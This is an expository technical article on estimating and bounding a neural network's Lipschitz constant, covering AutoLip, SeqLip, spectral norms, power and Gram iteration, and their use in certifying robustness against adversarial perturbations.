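# AutoLip and SeqLip: estimating a neural network's Lipschitz constant from its layer norms and singular vectors

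## Lipschitz constants, singular values and activation masks

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) introduced AutoLip and SeqLip, two methods for finding an upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. AutoLip combines the sensitivities of the network's individual operations. For an ordinary layered network, this amounts to multiplying one number per layer. SeqLip lowers that product by taking directions into account, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most.

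Much of the interest in the Lipschitz constant comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong after a change so small that a person hardly notices it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) constructed them for every network and every sample they studied. If a network's Lipschitz constant is small, a small change to the input cannot change the output much, so a reliable upper bound on the constant also limits this kind of failure.

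Formally, the Lipschitz constant L(f) of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y,

where ‖·‖ stands for ordinary Euclidean length. The function 3x + 1 has Lipschitz constant 3. The absolute value has constant 1, despite its kink at zero. The function x² has no finite constant, since its slope grows without limit.

### Bounds, estimates and what they can certify

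A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. Its margin on an input is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proved that no perturbation shorter than margin/(√2 · L) can change the decision if L is at least the true Lipschitz constant. The factor √2 appears because the gap between two scores can change by up to √2 times the length of the change in the whole score vector. With a margin of 2 and L = 10, no perturbation shorter than 2/(√2 · 10) ≈ 0.14 can change the decision.

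Suppose the true constant is 10, for which the formula gives a certified radius of 0.14. Overestimating the constant only shrinks the certified region. An estimate of 40, for example, gives a radius of 0.035, which is needlessly cautious but correct. An underestimate voids the certificate because the radius becomes too large. With an estimate of 5, the radius is 0.28, but the theorem does not cover perturbations of length between 0.14 and 0.28, so one of length 0.2 may well flip the decision.

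An upper bound, or certified bound, is a number proved to be at least L(f), and a lower bound is a number proved to be at most L(f). Any two inputs and their outputs give a lower bound, which is useful mainly for judging how loose an upper bound might be. An estimate is a number meant to be near L(f), without proof that it is above or below. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a small upper bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist.

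CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng and colleagues published in 2018, samples a network's gradient at random points near an input and extrapolates from the largest values to a Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. In it, a staircase function, which rounds its input up to the next step, sits in front of an ordinary network. Steep ramps replace the vertical jumps to keep the whole function Lipschitz. If the ramps take up a thousandth of the axis, the staircase has slope 1,000 on them and slope 0 everywhere else. Five hundred random points all miss the ramps with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%, and CLEVER then estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero. The staircase is contrived, but Goodfellow pointed out that saturated sigmoid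 units, whose gradients round to zero in finite precision, can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, and that the user receives no warning.

The exact version of SeqLip yields an upper bound, and the faster version for large networks yields an estimate. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists SeqLip in one place among the methods with certified bounds, which fits the exact version, and in another among those that "remain approximate", which fits the faster one.

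The Lipschitz constant defined above is global, because x and y range over all inputs. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, work with the local constant, which restricts x and y to a chosen region, such as a small ball around one image. The local constant is never larger than the global one, so it can certify a larger radius, as long as that radius stays inside the region. On a small network trained in the usual way, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that their upper bound was 39.9 times their estimate of the global constant, which was only 1.13 times their estimate of the local constants. Both estimates came from the largest gradients they could find and are therefore lower bounds, so the factor of 39.9 may overstate the gap between the upper bound and the true global constant. Even so, most of the slack on that network seems to have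 come from the bounding method, and little from the choice of a global constant.

AutoLip and SeqLip both estimate the global Lipschitz constant, so they cannot be used on some architectures. Luo and colleagues note that standard dot-product self-attention, the core operation of transformers, has no finite global constant.

### Singular values and the spectral norm

The Lipschitz constant of a single linear layer, x ↦ Mx + b, depends only on the matrix M, because the offset b cancels when one output is subtracted from another. It is the largest factor by which M can multiply a vector's length, called the spectral norm of M and written ‖M‖.

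The singular value decomposition gives the spectral norm together with the directions involved. Every real matrix factors as

M = UΣVᵀ,

where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and Σ is zero except for non-negative numbers on its diagonal, the singular values, in decreasing order. The matrix sends the first column of V to the first column of U times the first singular value, the second column of V to the second column of U times the second singular value, and so on. Any other unit vector is a mixture of the columns of V, and M stretches it by some intermediate amount. The spectral norm is therefore the largest singular value, and the first column of V is a direction in which M reaches it.

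The leading singular vectors of layer k are v_k, the first column of V, and u_k, the first column of U. The layer stretches the input direction v_k the most and maps it to the output direction u_k. The two vectors are unique, up to a joint change of sign, only if the largest singular value occurs once. The smaller the ratio r_k of the second singular value to the first, the more the layer stretches v_k relative to the directions orthogonal to it.

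For example, the matrix M_1 with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) sends the unit vector (1, 1)/√2 to (2√2, 0), which has length 2.83, and the perpendicular unit vector (1, −1)/√2 to (0, −√2), which has length 1.41. The images are also perpendicular, so these two unit vectors are the singular vectors. The spectral norm is 2√2, v_1 is (1, 1)/√2, u_1 is (1, 0) and r_1 is one half. The matrix maps the unit circle to an ellipse that is twice as long as it is wide, and its long axis is horizontal.

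### The Jacobian of a layered network

A layered network alternates linear layers, with matrices M_1 to M_K, and activation functions, which act on each coordinate separately. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Near a given input x, the Jacobian D_x f, the matrix of all partial derivatives, describes how the network responds to small changes. By the chain rule it is a product:

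D_x f = M_K diag(σ_{K−1}) M_{K−1} ⋯ M_2 diag(σ_1) M_1.

Here σ_k is the activation mask after layer k, which lists the slopes of the activation functions at their inputs, and diag(σ_k) is the diagonal matrix of those slopes. A ReLU has slope 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative, so multiplying by diag(σ_k) sets the coordinates of neurons with negative inputs to zero. If M_1 is the matrix from the example and there is no offset, the network input (1, 0) gives the activation inputs (2, −1), so the mask is (1, 0). Only the masks in a ReLU network's Jacobian change with x, because the weights are fixed.

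Other activations, such as tanh, have slopes between 0 and 1, so their masks have intermediate entries. Scaman and Virmaux give the sigmoid a Lipschitz constant of 1, which Luo and colleagues correct to 1/4. A bound computed with the older value is still valid but is four times larger than necessary for each sigmoid layer. GELU has slopes of up to about 1.13, so a bound that assumes slopes of at most 1 does not hold for it without an extra factor per activation layer. From here on, we assume that mask entries lie in [0, 1].

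The Lipschitz constant L(f) is the supremum of ‖D_x f‖ over all inputs, the largest value that the norm takes or approaches. L(f) cannot be smaller, because a tiny step from any x in the direction that the Jacobian stretches most moves the output by almost exactly ‖D_x f‖ times the length of the step. It cannot be larger, because on each short segment of the straight line from x to y, the output moves by at most the supremum times the segment's length. These lengths add up to ‖x − y‖, so the output moves by at most the supremum times ‖x − y‖ in total.

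ReLU networks have kinks where the Jacobian does not exist, so the argument does not directly apply there. Rademacher's theorem resolves most of this problem, because it guarantees that a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of volume zero. Jordan and Dimakis proved the full statement for functions with kinks and several outputs. At a kink, they replace the Jacobian with a set that contains all limits of nearby Jacobians and all weighted averages of those limits. A weighted average never has a larger norm than the largest norm among the matrices being averaged, so including the kinks does not increase the supremum of the Jacobian norms. *LipBaB* (2021) points out that, for ReLU networks, it is enough to consider the points where the network is differentiable.

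Software can compute the wrong gradient at points where the input to a ReLU is zero. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Jordan and Dimakis observe that PyTorch returns 2 for the derivative at x = 0, because it sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. Using that gradient as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant would give twice the true value. They also proved that the chain rule can fail in this way only for a set of weight settings of measure zero, so a network with generic weights is not affected.

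The formula reduces computing the Lipschitz constant to a search over masks. A ReLU network has finitely many masks, and L(f) is the largest norm among the masked products that some input produces. Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding this maximum exactly is NP-hard, even for two-layer networks, which is why bounds are needed.

### The product of spectral norms

The simplest upper bound follows in one line. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and the norm of diag(σ_k) is its largest entry, which is at most 1. The masks drop out and leave

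L(f) ≤ ‖M_K‖ · ‖M_{K−1}‖ ⋯ ‖M_1‖.

Scaman and Virmaux credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first bound of this kind for a neural network, and AutoLip extends it to arbitrary computation graphs. Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that neither a ReLU nor max-pooling increases the distance between two points, so each layer stretches distances by at most the spectral norm of its matrix. They computed the norms for AlexNet, an image classifier with eight linear layers, and found values between 2.75 and 11. The eight norms multiply to about 793,000, before any factor for the network's normalization layers. With that Lipschitz constant, a margin of 10 would certify the decision only against perturbations shorter than 0.000009.

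Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this product the trivial bound in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* and cite experiments in which it was too large by factors from 10² to more than 10²⁰. The source of that excess determines how much of it can be removed.

One source of the gap between L(f) and the product of the layer norms is misalignment between layers. The first layer stretches a small step by its full norm only if the step lies along v_1, and the step then comes out along u_1. To reach the product, the mask must preserve the step's length, and the result must point along v_2, or the second layer will stretch it by less than ‖M_2‖. The same must happen at every later layer for the same input. Scaman and Virmaux therefore state that the product equals L(f) only if each mask carries u_k exactly onto v_{k+1}. A mask can shrink coordinates but cannot enlarge them,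 so it can carry one unit vector onto another only if the two already coincide, up to sign, and every neuron on which u_k has a nonzero coordinate is fully on.

A network that applies M_1 from above, then a ReLU, then a second layer with a single output illustrates the effect of misalignment. The three second layers in the table all have norm √2, so the product of the layer norms is always 2√2 · √2 = 4. Because M_1 is invertible, every on-off mask occurs for some input, and L(f) is the largest norm over the four masks.

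| M_2 | v_2 | Product of norms | L(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (√2, 0) | (1, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1)/√2 | 4 | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| (0, √2) | (0, 1) | 4 | 2 |

In the first row, v_2 equals u_1 and the product is exact. In the second row, the two vectors are 45 degrees apart. The best mask has both neurons on and gives the Jacobian (1, 3), which has length √10 ≈ 3.16. With only the first neuron on, the Jacobian is (2, 2), which has length 2.83. In the last row, v_2 is perpendicular to u_1, so the leading direction of M_1 contributes nothing. The constant then comes from the second singular value and falls to r_1 = 1/2 of the product.

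The product of norms can also differ between sets of weights that compute the same function. Kuang and colleagues use the fact that a ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number. In the second network of the table, multiplying the first row of M_1 by 10 and dividing the first entry of M_2 by 10 leaves the function unchanged, so L(f) is still √10, but the product rises from 4 to about 28.4. The product grows without limit as the factor increases.

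The product of the layer norms can overestimate the Lipschitz constant even when the singular vectors align perfectly, because the activation masks it requires may never occur together. Kuang and colleagues give the example y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y). Each matrix is a single number, so misalignment is impossible, and the product is 10⁶. Reaching that value would require both ReLUs to be active at once, but the first is active only when x is positive, and the second then receives a negative input. So z is always 0, and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. SeqLip can reduce the overestimate due to misalignment, but it allows every combination of masks, so its bound in this example is still 10⁶.

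## AutoLip: a bound for any computation graph

The product of the layer norms bounds the Lipschitz constant of a network whose layers form a single chain, but many networks branch. A residual network, for example, adds each block's input back to its output. AutoLip bounds the Lipschitz constant of either kind of network by going through the operations in order and computing an upper bound on how fast each operation's result can change with the network's input.

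### The recursion

Libraries such as PyTorch represent a function as a computation graph, in which each operation takes the results of earlier ones. Scaman and Virmaux number the results θ_0 to θ_K. The input x is θ_0, the output f(x) is θ_K, and every result after the input has the form

θ_k = g_k(θ_0, …, θ_{k−1}),

where g_k is a simple function such as a sum, a sine or a linear layer. Write ∂_i g_k for the matrix of partial derivatives of g_k with respect to θ_i. The chain rule then expresses the Jacobian of each result through the Jacobians of the earlier ones:

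D_x θ_k = Σ_{i=0}^{k−1} ∂_i g_k · D_x θ_i.

The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. Replacing each partial derivative's norm with the largest value it can take gives AutoLip:

L_0 = 1, and L_k = Σ_{i=0}^{k−1} max ‖∂_i g_k‖ · L_i.

The input gets the value 1 because it changes as fast as itself. Every later node gets a sum over the earlier nodes, and those that g_k does not use add nothing because their partial derivatives are zero. By induction, L_k is at least the Lipschitz constant of θ_k, so the last value, L_K, is an upper bound on L(f). The pseudocode in the paper starts the sum at i = 1, which leaves out the input and would make every bound zero. The paper's worked example includes the input, as the formula above does.

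That example is the function ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x|, where ω is a fixed non-negative number.

| Node | Operation | Bound L_k |
|---|---|---|
| θ_0 | input x | 1 |
| θ_1 | θ_0 / 2 | 1/2 |
| θ_2 | the constant ω | none needed |
| θ_3 | sin θ_0 | 1 |
| θ_4 | θ_1 − ω θ_3 | 1/2 + ω |
| θ_5 | absolute value of θ_4 | 1/2 + ω |
| θ_6 | ln(1 + e^θ_1) | 1/2 |
| θ_7 | θ_5 + θ_6 | 1 + ω |

At θ_4, the partial derivatives are 1 and −ω, so the bound is 1 · 1/2 + ω · 1. The absolute value and ln(1 + e^t) both have slopes of magnitude at most 1, so θ_5 and θ_6 have the same bounds as their predecessors.

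The result, 1 + ω, is the exact Lipschitz constant, because the terms can approach their largest slopes at the same x. At x = 5π, the sine has slope −1 and the expression inside the absolute value is positive, so the second term has slope 1/2 + ω. The logarithm adds 0.4998. The total approaches 1 + ω at larger odd multiples of π.

The bound is too large when contributions cancel. Suppose a graph takes the input θ_0 = x and computes θ_1 = −x, then θ_2 = θ_0 + θ_1. The output is always x − x = 0, so the function's Lipschitz constant is 0. AutoLip gives L_1 = 1 and L_2 = 1 + 1 = 2, because taking norms removes the minus sign.

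Different graphs for the same function can give different bounds. If a single operation computed x − x, its derivative would be 0 and so would the bound. If the whole network is one operation, L_1 is the largest norm of the network's Jacobian, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. But finding that maximum is the original NP-hard problem. AutoLip avoids it by using operations whose derivatives are easy to maximize one at a time.

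### Chains, skip connections and paths

In a layered network, every operation has one predecessor, so each sum has a single term. A linear layer multiplies the running bound by ‖M_k‖, and an activation multiplies it by its own Lipschitz constant. If the activation constants are all 1, the final bound is the product of the linear layers' spectral norms.

A residual block computes x + g(x). The partial derivative of a sum with respect to each term is the identity matrix, which has norm 1, so the block's bound is 1 + L(g). If L(g) is not known exactly, an upper bound on it can be used instead. The bound is exact for g(x) = 2x, since the block then computes 3x. For g(x) = −x/2, the block computes x/2 and the bound is 1.5, three times the true constant.

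Stacking blocks multiplies these bounds. If each g has constant c, then n blocks have the bound (1 + c)^n, as *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) notes in a discussion of normalization. For 50 blocks, the bound is about 10¹⁵ with c = 1 and 117 with c = 0.1, and it stays above 1 for any positive c. If each block instead computes (x + g(x))/2, its constant is at most 1 whenever c is at most 1, so the bound for the whole stack is also at most 1.

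Some architectures concatenate two results instead of adding them. AutoLip again adds the two bounds, since each partial derivative has norm 1. Luo and colleagues prove a tighter bound for this case, the square root of the sum of the squared constants. With branch constants of 3 and 4, AutoLip gives 7 and their rule gives √(9 + 16) = 5. An implementation of AutoLip can use their rule at concatenation nodes without changing the rest of the recursion.

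Luo and colleagues also bound the Lipschitz constant of networks with skip connections, a result they believe is new. They assume that each node v applies a function h_v to each of its incoming results and adds the outputs. The bound is a sum over all paths from input to output, where each path contributes the product of the Lipschitz constants of the functions along it. In their example, three paths run from the input through separate nodes u_1, u_2 and u_3 to a common node v and then to the output t, and a fourth runs directly from the input to t. If every function has constant 2, each long path contributes 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 and the direct path contributes 2, so the bound is 26.

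Their proof assigns each node v a number S(v), which is 1 at the input and, at every other node, the sum of L(h_v) · S(u) over the predecessors u. This is AutoLip's recursion for graphs whose nodes add their inputs. In the illustration, S is 2 at each u, 2 · (2 + 2 + 2) = 12 at v and 2 · (12 + 1) = 26 at t. Expanding the brackets gives the sum over paths. AutoLip accepts any graph, although Luo and colleagues write that the 2018 paper deals strictly with sequential architectures. Their description fits only SeqLip and the experiments. A conference reviewer of Scaman and Virmaux's paper had already remarked that the experiments tested AutoLip only on sequential networks. Another called the algorithm a trivial contribution because it generalizes the familiar multiplication of norms.

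The path formula shows where the bound comes from, but the recursion is the practical way to compute it. Fifty residual blocks in a row have 2⁵⁰ paths, while the recursion needs about a hundred steps. When a network splits into consecutive pieces joined at single nodes, multiplying the path sums of the pieces gives the same bound as the path sum for the whole network. For two residual blocks whose branches have constants a and b, the four paths add up to 1 + a + b + ab, which equals (1 + a)(1 + b). Luo and colleagues recommend multiplying the bounds of the pieces and call the result significantly tighter than the path sum, but it is tighter only if some other method gives a better constant for at least one piece.

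### Constants and products

The weights of a network are also nodes of its computation graph. For a linear map, the graph has nodes θ_0 = x, θ_1 = W and θ_2 = θ_1 θ_0, and the partial derivative of θ_2 with respect to x is θ_1. The maximum of its norm over every possible value of θ_1 would be infinite. Scaman and Virmaux therefore maximize only over the values of nodes that depend on the input and hold all other nodes at their actual values. With θ_1 fixed at W, the bound is ‖W‖, which is exact. In practice, an implementation replaces every branch that doesn't depend on the input with a constant.

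This remedy does not help when a node multiplies two values that both depend on the input. The partial derivative with respect to one factor is the other factor, and AutoLip takes the maximum over all values of that factor. The bound for x · x is therefore infinite, which is correct because x² has no finite Lipschitz constant. The bound for sin(x) · sin(x) is also infinite, but the slope of this function is sin(2x), so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Using the fact that a sine lies between −1 and 1 would give a finite bound, 1 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 2.

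Self-attention multiplies a matrix of attention weights by a matrix of values, and both depend on the input. An infinite bound is correct for standard dot-product attention, which has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Finite bounds exist if the inputs stay within a ball. Luo and colleagues quote one that, for large balls, grows with the square of the radius and the square root of the sequence length.

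### Activation functions and pooling

AutoLip needs the largest absolute slope of each activation function. The table follows Luo and colleagues, who derive most of these values and check them numerically.

| Function | Lipschitz constant | Where the function reaches or approaches it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | any positive input |
| Leaky ReLU, ELU | the larger of 1 and α | positive inputs, if α is at most 1 |
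| Tanh | 1 | 0 |
| Softplus, ln(1 + e^x) | 1 | large positive inputs |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 | 0 |
| Swish, x · sigmoid(x) | about 1.10 | about 2.40 |
| GELU | about 1.13 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Softmax | 1/2 | two classes with probability near 1/2 each |

For leaky ReLU and ELU, the parameter α sets the slope for negative inputs and is usually below 1. The sigmoid's constant is 1/4 because its derivative is s(1 − s), where s is the sigmoid's value, and this product is largest at s = 1/2.

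GELU multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its slope is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the standard normal density, and reaches its maximum of 1.129 at x = √2. In a network with ten GELU layers, treating GELU's Lipschitz constant as 1 makes the computed product too small by a factor of 1.129¹⁰ ≈ 3.4. Swish has a similar shape to GELU.

AutoLip's bound can depend heavily on how the graph divides a function into operations. For example, if the graph computes Swish as x multiplied by sigmoid(x), the partial derivative of the product with respect to sigmoid(x) is x, which is unbounded, so AutoLip returns infinity. If Swish is a single operation, its factor is 1.10.

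Softmax turns a vector of scores into probabilities p_i. Each probability depends on every score, so softmax's Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of its full Jacobian matrix J. For a unit vector v, vᵀJv is the variance of an entry of v drawn at random with probabilities p_i. The variance of a quantity confined to an interval is at most a quarter of the interval's squared length, and two entries of a unit vector differ by at most √2. The norm is therefore at most 2/4 = 1/2. Luo and colleagues correct an earlier published value of 1.

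Pooling layers, which summarize neighbouring values, need the same care. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* gives the constant 1/√s for averaging over s positions and √s for adding over them. For an 8-by-8 map, s = 64 and the constants are 1/8 and 8. Scaman and Virmaux give max-pooling the constant 1, which is correct if the pooling windows do not overlap but can be too small if they do. For example, if one window covers the first two of three values and another covers the last two, the inputs (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are 1 apart, but their outputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), are √2 apart.

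### Finding a spectral norm without the matrix

AutoLip also needs the spectral norm of each linear layer. For a small dense layer, a standard singular value decomposition computes it. This is harder for a convolution, which slides a small kernel of weights across an image, because the matrix representing it is enormous. With 64 input channels, 64 output channels and images of 32 by 32 pixels, a 3-by-3 kernel has 36,864 weights, but the matrix is 65,536 by 65,536, or about 4.3 billion entries. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, point out that such matrices do not fit into a graphics processor's memory at practical sizes, and that the computation needed to decompose them grows with the cube of their size.

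Power iteration, a method from 1929, needs only the ability to multiply a vector by MᵀM. Scaman and Virmaux found a way to get this product from automatic differentiation, the procedure by which libraries compute gradients. For a linear layer f(x) = Mx + b, define

g(x) = ½ ‖f(x) − f(0)‖².

Subtracting f(0) removes the offset b, so g(x) = ½ ‖Mx‖² and its gradient is MᵀMx. The algorithm starts from a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with the gradient of g at v, divided by that gradient's length. After a chosen number of steps, it returns ‖f(v) − f(0)‖, which equals ‖Mv‖. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the layer, and the algorithm never has to store the matrix M in memory.

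The iteration works because MᵀM multiplies each right singular vector by the square of its singular value. Any starting vector is a combination of these singular vectors, and each step enlarges the component along the leading one, v_1, more than any other, until v points almost exactly along v_1.

The diagonal matrix M with entries 3 and 2 has spectral norm 3. If the starting vector v is (1, 1)/√2, ‖Mv‖ is √6.5 ≈ 2.55 before any step. One step multiplies the coordinates of v by 9 and 4, and after normalization ‖Mv‖ is 2.86. The next two steps give 2.97 and 2.99.

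The speed of convergence depends on r, the ratio of the second singular value to the first. Each step multiplies the component along the second singular vector by r² relative to the leading one. The error in the norm shrinks faster. Once v is close to v_1, it is multiplied by about r⁴ per step, because a small error in direction has a second-order effect on the length. In the example, r⁴ is (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20. Luo and colleagues state a more cautious rate, an error of order r^T after T steps.

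If r is 0.99, shrinking the unwanted component a hundredfold takes about 230 steps. Slow convergence affects the estimate of the norm less than the estimate of the direction. Any mixture of the first two singular vectors is stretched by at least 99% of the norm, so the estimated norm can be within 1% of the true value while v still points far away from v_1. This matters for SeqLip, which uses the singular vectors as well as the norms.

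The iteration also supplies the other vectors that SeqLip needs. Once v_1 is known, u_1 is Mv_1 divided by its norm. For the second singular value, Scaman and Virmaux say only that the algorithm can be repeated. The standard way is to subtract from v its component along v_1 at every step, which makes the second singular vector dominant. In the example, removing the component along (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), and the iteration returns 2. Repeating the procedure gives the later singular values, but an error in one vector carries over to the next. A block version iterates on several vectors at once and makes them perpendicular again after each step. Grishina and colleagues list one such method, PowerQR, as accurate for convolutions that pad the image with zeros, though the computation it requires grows with the number of pixels.

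### Why a stopped run is too low

The values 2.55, 2.86, 2.97 and 2.99 are all below 3 because the algorithm returns the stretch of one unit vector, and the spectral norm is the largest stretch of any unit vector. A run that stops early therefore returns a lower bound on the layer's norm. If the iteration in the example starts from (0, 1), it never moves and returns 2. A random start almost never lies exactly in such a direction, but it can be close to one and need more steps.

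AutoLip only adds and multiplies non-negative numbers, so an underestimate in any layer can only lower the final result, and errors compound across layers. One step in the example gives 95.3% of the true norm. With ten such layers in a chain, the computed product is 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 62% of the true product, and a certified radius based on it would be 1.6 times as large as one based on the true product. With three steps per layer, the product is about 2% too low. An underestimated product may still exceed L(f), since the product of norms is usually a loose bound, but it is no longer guaranteed to.

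Errors of this kind matter most for networks designed to have a small constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes chains of layers with constant at most 1 as by far the most common design for certifiable networks. Such a layer can be built by dividing its weights by their spectral norm, but if that norm is underestimated, the layer's constant will be above 1. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) allows the norm to be computed exactly with a Fourier transform or estimated with five steps of power iteration. It states that rescaling with either keeps the layer's constant at or below 1, but only the exact norm guarantees this.

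Coding mistakes can distort the estimate far more than slow convergence. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found a bug in the vector-rescaling step of the power iteration used by an existing certifier from Leino and colleagues. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. This hardly changes the true Lipschitz constant, but the certifier's estimate fell sharply. The certifier reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and safe against perturbations of length up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had called robust.

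### Upper bounds for a single layer

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, start from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the spectral norm. Replacing M with MᵀM squares every singular value, which makes the largest one larger relative to the others. After m replacements, the Frobenius norm of the current matrix, raised to the power 1/2^m, is an upper bound on the spectral norm of the original matrix.

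For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2, the starting value is √(9 + 4) ≈ 3.61. One replacement gives (81 + 16)^(1/4) ≈ 3.14, the next gives 3.01 and the third gives 3.0003. The values fall towards 3 and never go below it, so the user can stop at any step and still have a valid bound.

The gap between the singular values has little effect on how quickly Gram iteration converges. In the worst case, all the singular values are equal, and even with 512 of them, ten steps bring the bound to within 0.3% of the norm. In Delattre and colleagues' comparison, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000.

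But Gram iteration requires the matrix itself, so the gradient trick does not apply. For convolutions, Delattre and colleagues assume circular padding, in which the image wraps around at its edges. A Fourier transform then splits the layer's matrix into one small block per pixel. The layer with 64 channels and 32-by-32 images becomes 1,024 blocks of 64 by 64 entries. The algorithm runs on every block at once, and the largest result bounds the layer's norm.

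Most networks pad with zeros, and the norm computed with circular padding is not always an upper bound for them. On a row of three pixels, the kernel (1, −1) has norm 1.73 with circular padding and 1.80 with zero padding. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, extended the method to zero padding by convolving the kernel with itself at each step, which corresponds to forming MᵀM. They also proved that the bound converges quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step. The kernel nearly doubles in width each time, from 3 to 5, 9, 17 and 33, so memory limits the number of steps. For large images with circular padding, they derived bounds from a less demanding computation on smaller images.

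A quicker approach, which doesn't depend on the image size, is to reshape the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and compute that matrix's norm. Some methods use this norm in place of the convolution's norm, but it can be too low. For a single channel and a 3-by-3 kernel of ones, the reshaped matrix has norm 3, while the convolution multiplies a constant image by 9 away from the edges. Multiplying the reshaped matrix's norm by √(hw), where h and w are the kernel's height and width, gives an upper bound. In this example the bound is 3 · 3 = 9, which is exact for circular padding.

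Earlier work reshaped a convolution's kernel into a matrix in four ways and used the smallest of the four matrices' norms. Grishina and colleagues instead use the norm of the kernel as a four-dimensional array, which never exceeds any of those four. They proved that multiplying this norm by √(hw), where h and w are the kernel's height and width, gives an upper bound on the convolution's norm. The bound is at most √(hw) times the true norm, or 3 times for a 3-by-3 kernel. It holds for zero and circular padding, and a modified version covers convolutions that skip pixels.

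The theorem's guarantee is for the exact array norm, but Grishina and colleagues compute that norm with a generalization of power iteration. This method also approaches the norm from below, and it can converge to a value that is not the largest, so they advise running it several times from different starting points. The older bound from four reshaped matrices is looser but easier to certify, because Gram iteration can bound the norms of those small matrices from above.

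Rounding errors can make even Gram iteration return a value below the true spectral norm. To prevent this, Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a program against a mathematical specification. Their version of Gram iteration uses exact fractions, cuts each matrix entry to 16 decimal places to keep the numbers manageable, adds a bound on the resulting error, and rounds square roots up. The verifier confirms that the result is at least the spectral norm, taking a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms.

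The gap between two class scores depends only on the difference between two rows of the final matrix, so they multiply the other layers' norms by the length of that difference instead of the final layer's spectral norm. This length is at most √2 times that spectral norm, so the certificate is at least as strong as the one from the margin formula with √2.

The guarantee barely reduced certified robustness. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images against perturbations of length 0.3, while the unverified certifier reported 95.76%. Computing time was a bigger drawback. Tight bounds took 20 minutes for a clothing-image classifier and several hours for a classifier of small colour photographs, but each network needs this computation only once.

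## SeqLip: splitting the network into pairs of layers

For a layered network, AutoLip uses only the spectral norm of each layer, while SeqLip also uses the singular vectors. For each pair of consecutive layers, SeqLip computes the most that the two together can stretch a vector under any activation mask between them, then multiplies the results.

The derivation first lets the masks vary independently of the input, then divides each inner layer's singular values between its two neighbours, and finally replaces the norm of a product with a product of norms. The first and third steps can each push the result above the true constant, while the second only rewrites the same matrix.

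### Freeing the masks

The Lipschitz constant L(f) of a ReLU network f is the largest norm of the masked product M_K diag(σ_{K−1}) ⋯ diag(σ_1) M_1 over the masks that some input produces. These masks are hard to identify because each one depends on the input, the offsets and the earlier layers. Scaman and Virmaux avoid this problem by letting every mask entry take any value in [0, 1]. The largest norm under this relaxation is the free-mask bound. It is at least L(f) because the relaxed set includes all the masks that inputs produce.

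The entries may lie anywhere in [0, 1], but a search for the largest norm needs to try only 0 and 1. If all entries but one are fixed, the matrix has the form A + tB, where t is the remaining entry. Its norm is a convex function of t, so it is largest at an endpoint of the interval. Each entry in turn can therefore be moved to 0 or 1 without lowering the norm. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (Sbihi, Jan and Couellan, 2024) uses this argument to reduce a continuous problem to a search over on-off patterns.

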